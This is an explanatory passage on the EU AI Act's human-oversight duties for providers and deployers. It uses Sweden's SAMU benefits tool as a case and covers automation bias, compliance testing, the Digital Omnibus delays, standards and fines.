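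In any case, the claimant may not know whom to hold accountable. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system, but not who oversees it or how long that person spent on their case.

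## What the division means in practice since 2024

How an authority obtains its system also affects whom a claimant can hold accountable. In a 2024 article on social security, *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, Enqvist argues that an authority could avoid most of the AI Act's duties by buying a machine-learning system instead of developing one. The Act places far more duties on providers than on deployers, and the supplier would then be the provider. She thinks this could create gaps in accountability and legitimacy.

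The supplier must still perform those duties, but the public body deciding the claim is no longer responsible under the Act for the design of a tool it relies on. Enqvist contrasts this with the GDPR, under which an organisation that uses a system to process personal data has the same duties whether or not it developed the system.

### When a buyer becomes a provider

Enqvist qualifies her argument by noting that an authority that commissions a system under its own name is still the provider, even if a contractor writes all the code. Under Article 25 (Article 28 in the draft), a buyer can also become a provider by rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk product, or by giving an ordinary one a high-risk purpose.

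A modification is substantial if the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Enqvist expects that authorities would often have to adapt a purchased system to the details of benefits work, which makes a provider's duties harder for them to avoid. But the original provider has some control over what counts as substantial, because a customer that retrains the system on its own files remains a deployer if the provider's assessment already covers that retraining.

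An authority that becomes a provider needs information that perhaps only the original supplier has. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, specifies what the supplier must provide, including sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Suppliers can be fined for refusing, but they are exempt if they have clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

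### SAMU, built or bought

SAMU is a machine-learning tool that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses in claims for long-term sickness and disability benefits. It points caseworkers to passages in medical certificates that suggest an impairment or a limit on what the claimant can do. Enqvist (2024) writes in *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar?* that the agency developed it for cases with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. In 2022, such diagnoses accounted for 90% of new awards of activity compensation, which is for younger adults, and about half of new awards of sickness compensation. These cases are hard to assess because caseworkers usually lack medical training and doctors describe similar impairments in very different words.

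SAMU's design could influence decisions on claims, although the tool does not make them. The agency built it around its own method, which looks for a chain from diagnosis to impaired function to limited activity. Enqvist points out that Swedish law requires an individual assessment of the claimant's whole situation and does not make a complete chain a condition for benefits. She therefore examines whether the tool might lead caseworkers away from the legal test. A caseworker who read only the marked passages could refuse someone whose evidence satisfied the law but did not fit the chain.

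If SAMU is high-risk, the agency's duties depend heavily on where the system came from. The table assumes that the agency would buy a finished product and use it unchanged if it purchased the system.

| Duty under the adopted Act | Agency builds SAMU | Agency buys SAMU |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, govern the training data and document the system, Arts. 9–11 | Agency | Supplier |
| Write the instructions for use, Art. 13 | Agency | Supplier |
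| Design for oversight and identify the oversight measures, Art. 14 | Agency | Supplier |
| Assess conformity before sale or first use, Art. 43 | Agency | Supplier |
| Follow the instructions, assign overseers and monitor use, Art. 26 | Agency | Agency |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use, Art. 27 | Agency | Agency |

By buying the tool, the agency would pass to the supplier the duty to examine whether the chain is a safe basis for marking passages. The supplier would probably know less than the agency about Swedish benefits law, and if it asked the agency what to mark, it might end up using the agency's own method. The agency would still have to decide every claim under Swedish law, so a claimant could appeal against a wrong refusal, but the appeal would correct only that decision and might leave the tool unchanged.

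The impact assessment is one opportunity for the agency to find such problems. Article 27 requires public bodies to describe the risks to the people affected and how the bodies will implement human oversight. However, the description of oversight must follow the provider's instructions for use, so it starts from the provider's choices.

A buyer can regain some influence through its contract. Enqvist notes that in 2023 the European Commission published model clauses for public purchases of AI. The agency could demand an explanation of how SAMU selects passages, or an option to hide the markings until the caseworker has read the certificate. A large agency may be able to insist on such terms, but a small town buying a standard product has less bargaining power.

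### Whether SAMU is high-risk at all

Enqvist finds it unclear whether Annex III covers SAMU. The annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, but it is uncertain how closely a system must be involved in that evaluation. She compares SAMU with Insight, an American tool that flags possible quality problems in draft benefits decisions. Insight may be too remote from the eligibility assessment to be covered. SAMU is closer, but may still not be close enough. Enqvist warns that a narrow reading would give more weight to a system's direct part in decisions than to its cumulative effect on them.

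Article 6(3) of the adopted Act makes the answer even less certain. It exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. Finding passages for a caseworker to read seems preparatory, but a claimant could argue that SAMU profiles people when it looks for signs of impairment, because profiling includes automated processing that evaluates a person's health or performance at work.

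The provider first decides for itself whether its system is exempt. If it concludes that it is, it must document its reasons and register the system, and a national authority can later overrule it. Until that happens, the deployer has no duty under Article 26(2) to assign an overseer. The provider's view of its own product can therefore determine whether the Act requires any human oversight, which is a stronger form of the reliance on providers that Enqvist criticised in 2023.

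### Automation bias has causes on both sides

Even if SAMU is high-risk, the Act deals only indirectly with the danger that caseworkers will rely too much on its markings. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on making providers enable awareness of automation bias and does not adequately address two causes of that bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. SAMU's markings might discourage a caseworker from reading the rest of the certificate, and a heavy caseload would make it more tempting to skip the rest.

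A duty to enable awareness does not require anyone to change the markings or the caseload. It is also hard to enforce, because when a caseworker misses an unmarked passage, an authority cannot easily tell whether the provider failed to make her aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should have regulated the risk of bias directly.

As a remedy, they propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but a system that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

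This is a practical proposal, since experts can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend the Act. It would work better for design than for working conditions, because the presumption concerns the system, not the office where people use it. A standard could still affect deployers through the instructions for use. If it required providers to specify a maximum caseload or a minimum reading time there, Article 26(1) would oblige deployers to comply. That would protect claimants better but also give providers more say over how their customers work.

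### Checklists and experiments

A standard on automation bias is useful only if someone can test whether a system and its overseers meet it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* explains why this is harder than testing most other requirements. An assessor can set a threshold for accuracy and test a system's outputs against it, but the effectiveness of oversight depends on the system, the person and the workplace together.

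A checklist takes few resources and is easy to apply consistently, but SAMU could pass one even if caseworkers ignored the unmarked text. To test whether they do, an experimenter could give them certificates in which the tool had failed to mark a decisive passage, then compare how often they found it with how often colleagues working without the tool did.

Apart from their cost, experiments give results that depend on context. Experienced caseworkers with an hour per file might do well even if new ones with ten minutes did badly. Serious errors may also be rare. If SAMU missed a decisive passage in one certificate out of fifty, a tester using ordinary files would need about 2,500 files to observe fifty misses. Planting errors is faster, but planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, and people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

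Benefits decisions pose a further difficulty because the tester needs to know the right answer, and competent caseworkers may disagree about someone's capacity for work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* also raises the question of when to update a test. A new version of the model, a change of staff or a larger caseload could each make last year's result unreliable.

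The division of duties makes good testing less likely. The provider has to demonstrate compliance before sale, when it may not know who will oversee the system or how busy they will be. The deployer knows both, but the Act does not expressly require it to test whether its overseers catch errors. A sensible arrangement would have the provider run a full experiment with typical users and each deployer repeat a small part of it with its own staff. At present, deployers would have to do their part voluntarily.

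### When the duties start to apply

None of the high-risk duties had begun to apply by December 2026. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by listed product legislation. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

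Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider first sold a high-risk system, or put it into service, before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. SAMU is already in use, so if it is high-risk and its design doesn't change significantly, the agency has until that date. A bank using an old, unchanged credit-scoring system has no final deadline.

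The exception covers models rather than individual copies. If a supplier sold a welfare software model before December 2027 and a town bought an unchanged copy in 2029, neither would have to comply until August 2030. The rule also gives suppliers a reason not to change an old design, because a major improvement to its oversight features could make all the duties apply immediately.

The Omnibus removed machinery from this scheme almost entirely by moving it to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. It requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Those must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and some of the provider's other duties, but the Omnibus does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. Manufacturers will therefore have to make AI safety components that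 people can oversee, but the factories using them will have no express duty under these rules to assign a competent overseer, unless the Commission adds a similar duty or another law imposes one.

### Standards and guidance

The standard on human oversight was still unfinished in autumn 2026. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest.

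The standard EN 18229-1 was originally going to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. VDE, a German technology association, described a plan for it to cover the information in the instructions for use, including the competence that overseers need. EN 18229-1 now covers only logging, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN. Human oversight has moved to Part 3 of the series, which DIN published as a draft on 7 August 2026 and opened to public comment until 7 October.

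The draft's table of contents, also from DIN, suggests that it addresses several of the problems above, with clauses on overload, reaction times, training material and testing for automation bias. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from retrospective review, which bears on Enqvist's question of when people must oversee a system. Another clause sets conditions for measures that providers leave to deployers, followed by limits on residual risk. Depending on the final wording, this could stop a provider from meeting Article 14 by handing its customers a long list of tasks, though the provider would still write the list.

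Official guidance could help deployers more directly. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to cover Article 26, as well as Articles 8 to 15 and 25, in its guidelines on the high-risk rules, and to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. The guidelines could explain what "necessary support" means for a caseworker with two minutes per file, though only a court can settle what the law means. The European Parliament and Council set no fixed date for this part of the guidance, but want support in place in good time before the duties apply. National authorities can also advise deployers. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until harmonised standards are ready.

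### Fines and supervision

Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine for breaching their main duties. Under Article 99(4), it is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps. When setting a fine, an authority must consider how responsible the party was, given the technical and organisational measures it took. A software company that warned its customers about short reviews would have a better defence than one that advertised them.

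The equal maximum fine may have little effect on public deployers, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies. In a country that exempts them, the software company could be fined for a poor interface while the town faced no fine for the two-minute review. Article 99(4) also does not list the fundamental rights impact assessment among its duties, so penalties for skipping it depend largely on national rules.

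Different authorities may also supervise the provider and the deployer. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model. This authority covers the provider but not a separate deployer. If the welfare software were such a system, the AI Office would examine its design and a national authority would examine the town's staffing. A national authority that suspected a fault in the software could ask the AI Office to investigate, but might wait up to four months to learn whether it would.
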